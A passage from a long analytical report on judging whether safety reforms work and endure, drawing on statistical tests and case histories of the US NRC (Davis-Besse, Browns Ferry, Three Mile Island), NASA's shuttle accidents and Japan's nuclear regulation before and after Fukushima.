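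An indicator may also become a target. A regulator's budget might depend on reducing its count of 20 precursors a year. Suppose eight of them have an estimated risk of 1.2 in a million, and the other 12 average ten in a million. If analysts revise a few assumptions and the eight drop to 0.9 in a million, below the threshold for a precursor, the count falls by 40%, but the total estimated risk falls by less than 2%.

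The NRC uses its significant precursors in a performance goal that it reports to Congress. Its published analyses give outsiders some protection by letting them see which assumptions changed. The agency also adds up the risk of all precursors in an index, which is harder to improve by moving small events across a threshold. But a few events can dominate the index. Two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the index depends heavily on whether a rare event happens to fall within the decade.

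### Updating as each event arrives

The tests above run for a fixed period, but people look at the figures every month. A regulator that stops at the first favourable total has much more than a 5% chance of getting one by luck. A sequential test avoids this problem by setting limits that allow for continuous checking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War.

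The regulator keeps a score of how many times more probable the record so far would be if the rate of precursors had halved than if it had stayed the same. With an old rate of 20 precursors a year, the score after t years and k precursors is (½)ᵏ × e¹⁰ᵗ. Each precursor halves the score, and each month that passes multiplies it by about 2.3.

For roughly the same error rates as before, the regulator claims success if the score reaches 16, which is 80% divided by 5%, and abandons the claim if the score falls to 0.21, which is 20% divided by 95%. Between those limits it keeps watching. Seven precursors in nine months give a score of 14, and five more days without another would raise it past 16. Ten in six months, which is the old rate, give a score of 0.14, so the regulator would already have abandoned the claim.

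On average, this test takes roughly eight months if the rate has halved and five if it hasn't changed, compared with a year for the fixed test. It still needs enough events, though, so confirming a halved rate for an accident that happens once in ten years would take more than a century on average. The regulator must also choose both rates before the test starts, for the same reason that it must say in advance which result would count as failure.

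### Nuclear accidents before and after reform

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives 0.55 nuclear incidents a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year from then until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and slightly more than two a year afterwards. The number of reactors had also grown quickly, so the higher count after Three Mile Island doesn't by itself show that the reforms made matters worse.

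In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) gathered 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014, counting any unintended event at a nuclear facility that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They estimated each accident's cost in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation and lost output, plus $6 million for every death. To limit the effect of unreported small events, they concentrated on accidents costing at least $20 million. They divided each year's count by the number of reactors in operation and fitted a Poisson model whose rate could change over time.

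The accident rate per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards and dropped markedly around the time of Chernobyl. After that, any further decline was too small to be statistically significant. Wheatley and colleagues put the rate in 2014 at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. This may be slightly low, since their average for 1990 to 2014 was 0.0034. Using a larger set of 216 events, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette raised the range to 0.0025–0.0035 in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*.

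The median cost of a nuclear accident fell from $283 million to $77 million around 1980, soon after Three Mile Island, but the most expensive accidents became far more extreme. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of the 174 accidents studied. A regulator that tracked only the number of accidents or their median cost could have reported steady progress while the worst losses grew. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones.

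They concede that the industry probably also began reporting more small events, which would lower the median even if nothing had become safer. Their sources were in English, so they may have missed accidents elsewhere. They had no comparison group of reactors without the reforms, and reactor designs changed over the same decades. They also chose their dividing dates partly by where the data seemed to change, which makes a difference look more convincing than if they had fixed the dates beforehand. Cost is an imperfect measure of safety because it also depends on how many people live nearby and how many the government evacuates.

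Their forecasts are much less certain than their finding that the rate fell. They gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* later gave an estimate of 60 to 150 years. They also thought it was too early to say whether the changes made after Fukushima had reduced the risk. The power calculation supports this, because with about one accident a year above $20 million, detecting a halved rate would take about 20 years, until the early 2030s.

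### Can anyone show that a system is extremely safe?

For some equipment, regulators require failure rates too low to measure in advance. The FAA expects each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion flight-hours between failures. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) points out that a single unit would take over 114,000 years to run that long. By the rule of three, the unit would have to run three times that long without failing to support the claim with 95% confidence. Testing many units at once shortens the test, but not nearly enough to make it practical.

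John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* that even the most rigorous assessment of a complex system can contain errors that nobody can detect beforehand. Engineers get around the limit on testing time by testing parts separately and multiplying their failure rates. If each of two pumps fails once in 10,000 hours of use and either can do the job alone, the chance of losing both in the same hour seems to be one in 100 million. This holds only if the pumps fail independently. Fukushima's safety assessment made a similar, incorrect assumption about the plant's backup generators.

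A test must also resemble real conditions in every way that matters, and engineers can't be sure they know all of those ways. The FAA fires dead birds into running jet engines, yet experts still argue about which birds to use, how many and how fast. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, describes a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability requires engineers to foresee problems that are ten times rarer. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% means anticipating problems that arise once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000. He calls the failures that engineers fail to foresee "rational accidents" because competent people had good reasons for the mistaken beliefs behind them.

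One objection is that airliners are about as reliable as the FAA's calculations predict. Downer agrees that they are, but he attributes this to long service and stable designs. Manufacturers change their aircraft slowly, fly them for millions of hours, investigate every failure and correct what they find. The FAA can then predict that a new model will perform much like its predecessors. Concorde, which departed radically from earlier designs, had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, and Downer concludes that it was much less reliable than ordinary airliners. An aircraft that crashes once in a million flights would have about a 5% chance of crashing in 50,000, so his conclusion is plausible, although it depends on a single accident.

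Reactors don't have this advantage, in his view, because there are only about 400 of them and their designs vary widely. To show by counting alone that serious accidents happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, 400 reactors would have to run for 750 years without one. His argument also weakens the study by Wheatley and colleagues, who had to treat the world's reactors as similar enough to share one accident rate. But a claim of extreme safety is much easier to refute than to confirm. Three serious accidents in 10,000 reactor-years would rule out a calculated rate of one in 100,000.

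Another reply is that precursors supply information long before there are enough accidents to count. Downer himself credits the study of close calls with much of aviation's progress. Precursors are less useful for discovering dangers nobody has thought of. The NRC calculates the risk of each precursor with a model of the plant, so if the model leaves out a sequence of failures that leads to disaster, an event in that sequence may look harmless.

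The remaining reply is that nobody relies on accident counts alone. Strigini (2025) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that if accident-free driving is the only evidence that a vehicle is safe, its makers will have to wait a long time. Bayesian reasoning adds other evidence by starting with a probability based on what people already know, such as test results and the kind of fix, and adjusting it as events come in.

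Suppose accidents happened once every ten years on average before a reform, and an outsider thinks the reform is equally likely to have halved that rate or changed nothing. Ten years without an accident would raise the outsider's probability that the reform worked from 50% to only 62%. Someone who started at 90% would end at 94%, and a sceptic who started at 10% would end at 15%. A year with ten precursors instead of the usual 20 would be far more informative, raising the outsider's probability that the precursor rate had halved from 50% to 96%.

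Bayesian reasoning only partly answers Downer. It lets a regulator combine evidence from inspections, tests and precursors into one judgment, but for extremely rare accidents the result depends mostly on the starting probability. If that probability comes from the tests and models he distrusts, the conclusion depends on them too. A regulator can at least publish the starting probability and its reasons for choosing it, so that outsiders can substitute their own.

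Service records are evidence only about the system that produced them. Strigini notes that the statistical argument assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. If a depot replaces its valves with a new model or doubles its pumping speed, an outsider may learn very little about the new arrangement from several good years with the old one.

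## Checking whether the fix lasts

A fix that passes every test in its first year can still be gone by its tenth. After a near-accident at a reactor in Ohio, the NRC found that its own earlier reforms had not lasted. It then set up a programme to make later reforms last, but the programme soon had the same problem.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 7 March 2002 FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the six-inch-thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Some of the tubes that run through the lid had cracked and leaked cooling water containing boric acid, which ate through the steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the pressure. It was not designed to do that, and it had begun to bulge and crack. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the core would probably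 have melted if the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed.

The NRC had plenty of warning. Its inspectors at the plant knew about boric acid deposits on the lid and in the air monitors, but did not recognise what they meant. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. It also knew that French plants had found the same kind of corrosion. In an internal memo of December 1994, it accepted that a leak could corrode a lid, but concluded that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength. A conclusion like this needs a validity period, a stated time or set of conditions after which somebody must renew the finding of safety. The memo's estimate could have set one, but the NRC did not change its inspections to look for the corrosion.

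In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked plants like Davis-Besse to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March, and they agreed on mid-February. NRC staff estimated that running with uninspected tubes raised the frequency of core damage by about one in 18,500 per year, more than five times the level at which the agency would generally refuse a licence change. GAO's consultants thought this estimate was too low because it left out corrosion. NRC officials replied that the extra risk would last only seven weeks. At the NRC's *Briefing on Status of Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Recommendations* (2004), a commissioner recalled that a later preliminary analysis had estimated the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000, well above the threshold for a significant precursor.

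The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency rejected two because it thought existing procedures already covered them. Some of the issues resembled ones the NRC had found in earlier assessments of itself, so the task force asked the agency to find out what had happened to the earlier fixes.

### What had happened to the earlier fixes

NRC staff finished that review in August 2004, after looking at how the agency had followed up problems at the Millstone, Indian Point and South Texas plants. They concluded that corrective actions, "although initially effective", had not always stayed so, according to NRC's *Briefing on Institutionalization and Integration of Agency Lessons Learned* (2006). They found six kinds of failure, and the table illustrates each with the invented fuel depots.

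| Kind of failure | What it could look like at the depots | When somebody could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff made the change and later undid it | Crews disconnect alarms they are tired of hearing | Only by going back |
| Staff did not fully make the change | 36 of the 40 depots have alarms | At closure, by counting |
| The change did not fully address the original problem | The alarm sounds too late for anyone to shut the valve | At closure, with a realistic test |
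| The action led to nothing measurable | The regulator urges depots to take more care | As soon as the regulator writes it down |
| Staff closed the item before finishing the work | The regulator accepts an order form for the alarms as proof | At closure, with a visit |
| The due date kept changing | December becomes June, then December again | At the first missed date |

Only the first kind is decay. The other five were detectable by the time the NRC closed the item, so some fixes that seemed to wear off had never been finished or had never suited the problem.

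The reviewers named four root causes. The NRC had no agency-wide corrective action programme, no central system for tracking the actions, weak practices for closing them, and no requirement to review later whether they worked. It had been inspecting nuclear plants' own corrective action programmes for years. In May 2004, GAO had similarly criticised the agency for having no way to track over the longer term whether its responses to incidents stayed effective.

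These root causes do more to explain why nobody noticed the failures than why fixes lapsed. Officials at the 2004 briefing better explained the lapses. Luis Reyes, the NRC's most senior manager, said the agency had sometimes undone an earlier fix by something it did later. The lessons from Millstone and South Texas were in a small computer system that he called "an island in the ocean". Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said the NRC solved problems on the chairman's own list, but those further down could get lost as managers changed jobs. He thought none of the managers in front of him had held the same post a year earlier.

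### A programme with a ten-year horizon

The NRC issued the rules for its Lessons-Learned Program in August 2006. Loren Plisco, who led the team that designed it, told the commissioners that the agency had many "Type A people" who liked to finish an action, tick it off and move on. The programme was supposed to make them plan how to keep a problem fixed as well as how to fix it.

A board of senior managers decides which lessons to admit, and each has to meet four criteria:

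1. It has significant implications for safety, security, emergency preparedness or the organisation, or could affect many plants.
2. Failing to make the fix permanent could reasonably be expected to threaten one of the agency's strategic goals, or the fix would substantially improve the safety of NRC employees.
3. Somebody has found the root cause or can find it.
4. The NRC is able to act on it.

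The office in charge then writes a corrective action plan, which must cover the root cause, how far the problem extends, how the office will keep the change in place, and how it will later judge success. The board approves the plan and closes the item when the work is done. The NRC then opens a new item for the effectiveness review. This separate item is probably the best feature of the design, because the review stays open after the first item is closed.

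The team also changed how the agency tracks recommendations. Previously, the NRC might send an office a report with 20 recommendations as a single action, which made it hard to tell five years later what had happened to each one. Under the new system, each recommendation would have its own entry. The programme's rules also include the reasons for them, so that anyone who wants to change a rule can see its purpose.

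Plisco said the aim was to make sure a fix stayed in place over the long term, "say ten years". But he gave six months and two years as examples of when a review might be due, which leaves most of the decade without a review.

Before issuing the rules, the team tried out effectiveness reviews on six events from 1990 to 2000. Nobody had a list of the agency's significant past events, so the team compiled one, partly by asking staff what they remembered. Documents from before 1999 were especially hard to find. Reviewers sometimes had to interview the people who had made the fix. Those people knew the most about it but were not the best judges of whether it had worked.

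The six reviews found no outstanding safety issues or significant deficiencies, but they did find three problems. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the NRC had set out to fix its communications with its staff at nuclear sites. It lost contact with them again in the 2005 hurricane season, partly because they had to go outside to use the satellite equipment. The other two problems came up in the review of the steam generator tube failure at Indian Point 2 in 2000. The reviewers could not confirm that anyone had inspected the plant's improved programme for maintaining its tubes, and they found an unfinished action that was not in any tracking system.

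Commissioner Gregory Jaczko immediately objected to the entry criteria. He pointed out that a task force on leaks of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, had just sent its recommendations to the board and that none had qualified. One of them asked for assurance that plants would detect leaks before radioactive material left the site. A senior manager answered that the NRC had assigned every one of those recommendations to an office anyway. This meant they would still get done, but without the long-term follow-up that was the programme's purpose.

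### The Davis-Besse reforms, one year on and later

The NRC accepted 49 Davis-Besse recommendations. It had completed 40 by December 2004 and 48 by February 2008, according to its *Status of Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Recommendations* (2008). The remaining one concerned permanent rules for inspecting reactor lids. The NRC had ordered stricter inspections in February 2003, but five years later it was still writing them into its regulations.

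Staff had completed effectiveness reviews for 32 of the 49 recommendations and marked the other 17 as not requiring one. Some of these exemptions make sense, since a one-off study leaves nothing to revisit. Others are more concerning, such as the one for a recommendation that the NRC improve its requirements on leaks from the reactor's cooling system. Staff decided that tighter requirements would reduce the risk too little to justify the cost, so they changed none of them. They then marked the recommendation complete, with no effectiveness review because there was no change to review. Their reasoning may well have been sound, but an outsider counting completed recommendations would have assumed that the requirements were now stricter.

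The reviews that took place were mostly early and fairly undemanding. Managers had committed to doing the first group, on cracking and corrosion, within a year of closing each item. For four recommendations on how inspectors follow up unresolved problems, the main evidence was a focus group in March 2005. Its members agreed that the changes were helping and cited some worsening equipment trends that inspectors might otherwise have missed. For a fifth recommendation, staff read 30 inspection reports, which is better evidence, but two of their four checks were whether the NRC had issued the new procedure and whether inspectors were using the latest version.

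One reform was meant to keep earlier fixes from being lost. After finding that it had dropped four inspection procedures it still needed, the NRC restored them and told staff to look back through four years of changes before altering its inspection manual. A review judged four years to be enough, but staff could still miss a safeguard added five years earlier.

Later checks by outsiders gave less favorable results. The task force had asked the NRC to audit plant owners' promises properly. In 2005 the responsible office found that the audits were on schedule and that the NRC's project managers had generally gained confidence in the owners' systems. Six years later, the inspector general's audit showed that many project managers did not check the plants themselves and that the NRC had no complete list of promises. The responsible office had already noticed in 2005 that some owners had no complete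 list of their own, but had left the matter for later.

Another reform was a single website where inspectors could look up past problems at other plants. NRC's *Significant Improvements Resulting from Implementation of the Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* described it as one page that brought together many separate databases and web sources. By the time of GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013), the site was still running, but it linked to more than a dozen search tools and did not explain how to use them. A search for one kind of pump could miss records because manufacturers called it by different names. Several inspectors said they would rather contact a colleague than use the site.

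But GAO also found that inspectors now regularly checked reactor lids for corrosion, which they had not done before 2002. The fix most directly tied to the accident was therefore still in use 11 years later.

### Economy or decay?

When the Lessons-Learned Program was two years old, its board reported that it had screened 36 items between August 2007 and July 2008 and admitted two (Wiggins, 2008, *Annual Update of the Lessons-Learned Program and Annual Lessons-Learned Program Review*). One concerned weaknesses in how the NRC licensed radioactive sources, and the other concerned its management of large computer contracts. The number admitted was low partly because the 36 included audits of the agency's accounts and other routine reports. But the board also declined to admit lessons from a spill of highly enriched uranium at a fuel factory in Tennessee and from inattentive security guards at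 the Peach Bottom plant, and left both to the agency's ordinary offices.

The board then recommended ending the reviews of older cases after fiscal 2009. It had found no major issues, believed it had already revisited the cases most worthy of attention, and no longer thought the work was worth the money.

There is a reasonable case for not reviewing older cases. Old documents were hard to find, and some of the old fixes no longer mattered. For instance, security rules had changed so much since an intruder drove into Three Mile Island in 1993 that reviewing the fixes made at the time would have achieved little. The programme's rules did not explicitly require reviews of older cases, and it would still review new items.

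The case against is stronger. The two reviews a year took about 0.6 of one employee's time, in an agency with several thousand staff. The board and the team that designed the programme had looked at only seven cases between them. Even if they had picked these at random and found nothing wrong, a third of the NRC's other old fixes could plausibly have failed. Wiggins wrote that the reviews had found the old corrective actions implemented and effective, but the 2006 reviews had found three that had failed, gone unverified or never been finished.

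In the same paper, the board also suggested that status reports come every quarter instead of every month, and that the programme's manager no longer work for the agency's top official. Each change is defensible, and the board also wanted a proper method for effectiveness reviews, which the rules still lacked. Together, though, the changes meant less attention from the agency's leaders, which McGaffigan had identified as what kept lessons from being forgotten. It is reasonable to drop a particular old case because it no longer matters, but replacing the only routine review of old cases with two new items a year looks more like the start of decay. The board could have kept one randomly chosen old case a year for half the work.

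The programme's later history is uncertain. In 2013 GAO listed the NRC's formal methods for learning lessons about reactor oversight, including five agency-wide programmes, but the Lessons-Learned Program was not among them. After Fukushima the NRC had set up a separate task force, and a directorate of more than 20 people to carry out the task force's recommendations. The older programme's absence from the list suggests that it had become marginal or dormant, because GAO was looking for programmes of this kind. But GAO did not say that it had ended, and the list may have been incomplete. An outsider could find out by asking the NRC for the board's most recent minutes and the latest effectiveness reviews of the two items admitted in 2007.

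### NASA after Challenger and Columbia

NASA, the US space agency, has been through a similar cycle with worse results. The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because a seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. All seven crew members died. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept it. A presidential commission's recommendations included a safety office independent of the shuttle programme and reporting directly to the head of NASA. The agency created a new safety office that year.

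On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. In August the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on most of the flights for which it had pictures, and that managers had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. The board concluded that schedule pressure, a quiet safety organisation and a tolerance of unexpected damage had returned by the time of the accident.

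The board found that part of the reform had never met the commission's intent. The new safety office had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in NASA, who were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. Other parts of the reform had weakened over time. The shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power during the 1990s. In 1995 a review team called the shuttle mature and reliable and proposed cutting back safety work that had grown after Challenger. The NRC board made much the same argument in 2008, that a run of good results had made the checking unnecessary.

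The Columbia board wanted NASA to carry out 15 of its 29 recommendations before the shuttle flew again. An outside task group judged in 2005 that NASA had met 12 of them but had not fully met the other three, which were to stop the tank from shedding debris, make the shuttle better able to withstand impacts, and give crews a way to repair damage in orbit. NASA launched Discovery that July anyway. A large piece of foam came off the tank and missed the shuttle, and NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year.

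The task group did what a checker should do at closure, and its verdict on the debris proved correct within weeks. But its work ended that summer, so it could not check whether the 12 completed changes lasted. The Columbia board had made one longer-term recommendation, that NASA recertify the whole shuttle before flying it beyond 2010. This set a validity period, so recertification would be due even if nobody had noticed a problem.

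### When to go back

Suppose a regulator makes 20 fixes and each has a 5% chance of lapsing in any year. A review after one year will find one lapsed fix on average. After ten years, about eight will have lapsed, seven of them since the review. Real fixes don't lapse at a steady rate, but the NRC's experience with its audits suggests that a good result in the first year is weak evidence of a good result in the sixth.

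More frequent reviews would help, but it also matters what they look for, because fixes decay for different reasons.

| Cause of decay | Example | Check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who knew the reason leave | NRC managers changed jobs and lessons got lost | Ask recent arrivals to carry out the procedure and explain what it prevents | Years 3 and 7 |
| A later reform removes the safeguard | The NRC dropped four inspection procedures that it still needed | Find out which accident led to the safeguard, however long ago | Before any change to it |
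| Money or staff shrink | The shuttle's budget fell through the 1990s | Compare staff, visits and inspection hours with the figures at closure | Every year, with the budget |
| Quiet years make warnings seem normal | NASA managers got used to foam coming off | Have outsiders review the faults that managers have accepted | Every year |
| Equipment ages or conditions change | Old fuel-gauge probes arced at far lower voltages than new ones | Test without warning, under current conditions | Year 5, and before any validity period ends |
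| The checking itself stops | The NRC's board advised ending its reviews of old cases | Have an outside auditor publish when somebody last checked each fix | Year 10, and before anyone ends the checks |

The dates are judgments based on staff turnover. NRC project managers who moved on for ordinary reasons had spent an average of 3.4 years with their plant, so by the third or fourth year many of the people using a new procedure will have arrived after it was introduced. An organisation with lower turnover could wait longer. Checks on later reforms can't be scheduled, because nobody knows when the next reform will come. They matter most during a general overhaul of the rules, such as the one a presidential order started at the NRC in 2025, when staff may rewrite hundreds of requirements at once and have little time to look up where each came from.

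The fifth-year test can be small. In the invented depot example, crews had disconnected 11 of the 40 alarms by the fifth year. Surprise tests at ten depots chosen at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one disconnected alarm. Finding even one would be a reason to test the other 30 depots.

This schedule would still take a lot of staff time if a regulator applied it to every fix. The NRC's reviewers complained, with some justification, that they had spent time on minor suggestions as well as important lessons. A regulator can keep the full schedule for fixes whose failure could kill people and check a random sample of the rest. The office that made the change should do the early reviews because it knows where to look. By the fifth year, someone with no stake in the result should take over, with the original staff available to explain what they did.

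Some safeguards become obsolete, and a regulator should be able to retire them. When it retires one, it should publish the reason, name the accident the safeguard was meant to prevent, and say what now does the same job. If nobody at the agency can identify what does that job, the safeguard should stay until somebody can.

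## The record of nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators made several large promises long enough ago that an outsider can now ask all four questions: whether they made the promised change, whether it works, whether the danger fell, and whether the change lasted. The oldest promise took the longest to keep.

### Fire protection after Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a lit candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables. The flame ignited the sealing material and then the cables. The fire burned for almost seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*. Operators could not monitor the reactor normally and had to make emergency repairs to shut it down.

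The fire showed that one blaze could disable a safety system and its backup together. In 1980 the NRC therefore required older reactors to keep at least one set of shutdown cables and equipment safe from fire. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) lists three main ways to do it:

- more than 20 feet of clear space between the two sets, with fire detectors and sprinklers
- a barrier that resists fire for three hours
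- a barrier that resists fire for one hour, with detectors and sprinklers

Newer reactors had similar conditions in their licences. An inspector could check the first option with a tape measure, but most promises are harder to check.

Many older plants could not meet the rule, and by 2001 the NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions. These often let plants rely on staff to operate equipment by hand during a fire, such as by walking to a valve and turning it, instead of on a barrier that would make this unnecessary. One site relied on 584 of these manual actions. Officials at another said staff would need to carry out more than 20 within 25 minutes. To get an exemption, a plant had to show that it could still shut down safely, so an exemption isn't a broken promise. But some plants used manual actions without written approval, and a few said NRC officials had approved them verbally. The agency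 had no central record of which manual actions each plant relied on.

Other plants met the rule with fire wrap, a protective material around the cables. The most common brand, Thermo-Lag, passed its manufacturer's tests but failed later ones. In 1992 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had accepted falsified results. Samples burned by government scientists gave off about as much heat as fire-retardant plywood, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-82* (1992). In an internal memo that August, NRC staff accepted the inspector general's findings and acknowledged "shallow reviews" and poor follow-up of earlier warnings.

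The following year the NRC's chairman promised Congress that the agency would assess all fire wraps. Small tests in 1993 raised doubts about another brand, Hemyc, but the NRC did not begin large-scale tests until 2001 and did not tell plants what to do about the failures until 2006. In January 2008 the inspector general reported that the agency had not completed the assessments. NRC officials said they had kept the promise and that testing was the plants' job. Two years later the agency relied on information from plant operators to conclude that the wraps were adequate, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012).

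Plants with faulty fire barriers often used fire watches, in which staff patrol an area looking for smoke. This is sensible for a week or two, but one plant did it for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals. In 2008 GAO asked the NRC to limit how long such stopgaps could last, but the agency set no limit. The number of plant areas with stopgaps older than 18 months rose between June and December 2011.

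In 2004 the NRC offered an alternative standard that let a plant calculate which fires were most likely to damage the reactor and focus its protection on those fires. This had advantages for old plants with hundreds of exemptions, and one two-reactor site expected to drop more than 1,200 manual actions. But the standard also replaced an easily measured distance with models that few people could check, and GAO found that the models had little data because serious fires were so rare.

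The switch was slow. In 2012 the NRC expected to rule on all 47 participating reactors by 2016, but its *List of NFPA 805 Plant Status* (2017) still showed the two at Prairie Island in Minnesota as awaiting a decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained in *Fire When NOT Ready* that later plants were taking longer than the first two. In May 2017, Lochbaum counted a dozen reactors that still did not comply with the fire rules (*Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough*).

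Browns Ferry itself applied in 2013 and won approval in 2015, with a deadline for the remaining work. In July 2019 its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), asked for more time to finish the last two modifications, one of them until autumn 2020, more than 45 years after the fire. TVA (2019) explained that new equipment for monitoring the transformers' heat detectors had revealed old wiring faults, which nobody could safely repair while the reactor was running. Neither modification affected the plant's calculated fire risk, so the remaining danger was probably smaller than the long delay suggests.

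The danger from reactor fires has probably fallen since 1975, because before then the fire rules for reactors were much like those for coal plants. According to NRC officials, no fire after 1975 had threatened a US reactor's ability to shut down as of 2012, although plants had reported 152 fires since 1995. Having no such fires in 37 years is still compatible with an average rate of one every 12 years.

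### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. That October the commission made 44 recommendations and concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed to change its organisation, procedures and, above all, attitudes.

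The NRC's 1980 action plan turned much of this into numbered tasks. Plants had to install a direct indicator of whether relief valves were open, improve their control rooms, train operators better and put an engineering adviser on every shift. New rules also required emergency plans for the area around each plant. Some early deadlines were unrealistic, so in 1982 the agency began agreeing on separate schedules with each plant for some of the larger jobs. Its early 1990s status reports showed nearly all the work complete. They recorded separately whether the plant said it had finished a task and whether the NRC had verified it, which makes this part of the record unusually good.

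The Kemeny commission's most radical proposal was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single head whom the president could remove. Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more power. The commission also wanted a standing committee to watch both the agency and the industry, but Carter created a temporary one that ended in 1981. It also wanted stocks of potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, for people near reactors. The NRC resisted for two decades, partly because it thought evacuation was more useful, and in 2001 required only that states consider stocking it.

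Some changes did not last. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC created an office to study operating data from all plants for warnings, but in 1999 it abolished the office and divided the work among other offices. The resident inspectors, whom the agency extended to every site after the accident, are still there. Evidence of the change of attitude is harder to find, and the NRC's failure to recognise the corrosion at Davis-Besse suggests that the change was incomplete or had faded. The accident rate per reactor fell in the decade after the accident, but nobody can say how much of that was due to the action plan.

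### Japan before and after Fukushima

In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator disclosed that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records, including records of cracks in reactor parts. An engineer who had inspected the reactors for an American contractor had told the government about the falsification two years earlier, and officials had passed his name to TEPCO. The company's top executives resigned, and by April 2003 it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

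The government then made operators' own inspections a legal duty, raised the penalties and set up a new technical body to help the regulator inspect. The regulator later ordered every power company to search its records for other concealed problems. In 2007 Hokuriku Electric admitted hiding a 1999 incident in which control rods had slipped and started an unplanned chain reaction. That counts partly in the reform's favour, because the search found something. But on 28 February 2011, eleven days before the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO told the regulator that it had failed to inspect 33 pieces of equipment at the plant.

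A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulator had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the plant. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave it no specific instructions. So the reforms of 2003 had dealt with false records but had not ended the regulator's reluctance to confront the company.

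Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), started work in September 2012 with five commissioners and many staff from the bodies it replaced. It can make existing reactors meet new standards, and it has used its powers against influential companies. In 2020 the owner of the Sendai plant had to shut a reactor because it had missed the deadline for an anti-terrorism facility. In 2024 the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, something the old regulator had never done.

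Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's largest plant, was a harder test for the NRA. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's pass to enter the control room. TEPCO told the NRA's staff the next day, but they did not tell the commissioners until January 2021. In the meantime, the commissioners endorsed TEPCO's fitness to run the plant. The NRA then found that intrusion detectors had been out of order at more than a dozen places and that the substitutes were inadequate. In April 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the plant, and it lifted the ban in December 2023 after more than 4,000 hours of inspection. The NRA punished TEPCO severely and followed up thoroughly, but its internal reporting had failed while the commissioners were judging TEPCO's fitness.

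In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have manipulated earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, which is in one of Japan's most dangerous seismic zones. It had told the NRA that it generated 20 simulated earthquakes and used the one closest to the average. In fact it had produced many sets and chosen among them. The NRA had broadly accepted the resulting estimate in 2023 and learned of the problem only from a tip in February 2025. It suspended its review of the plant and inspected the company's headquarters.

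Compared with 2002, the authority acted faster on the tip and imposed a real penalty. But its reviewers had examined the estimate for years without discovering how the company had chosen the data. They could have asked for every simulation and picked the representative one themselves.

Japan has also loosened a limit it set after Fukushima. In 2012 it restricted reactors to 40 years of operation, with a single extension of up to 20. A 2023 law lets owners exclude from this total some of the time their reactors spent shut down, so a reactor may now run more than 60 years after it first started. The NRA approved its part of the change by four votes to one.

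### What other countries did after Fukushima

Besides gauges for spent fuel pools, the NRC's orders of March 2012 required plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the reactor if all normal power failed. Older boiling-water reactors also needed stronger vents. Inspectors checked the portable equipment and the gauges in the same round of visits, which they finished in 2019. On the first question, this is among the best-documented promises any regulator has made.

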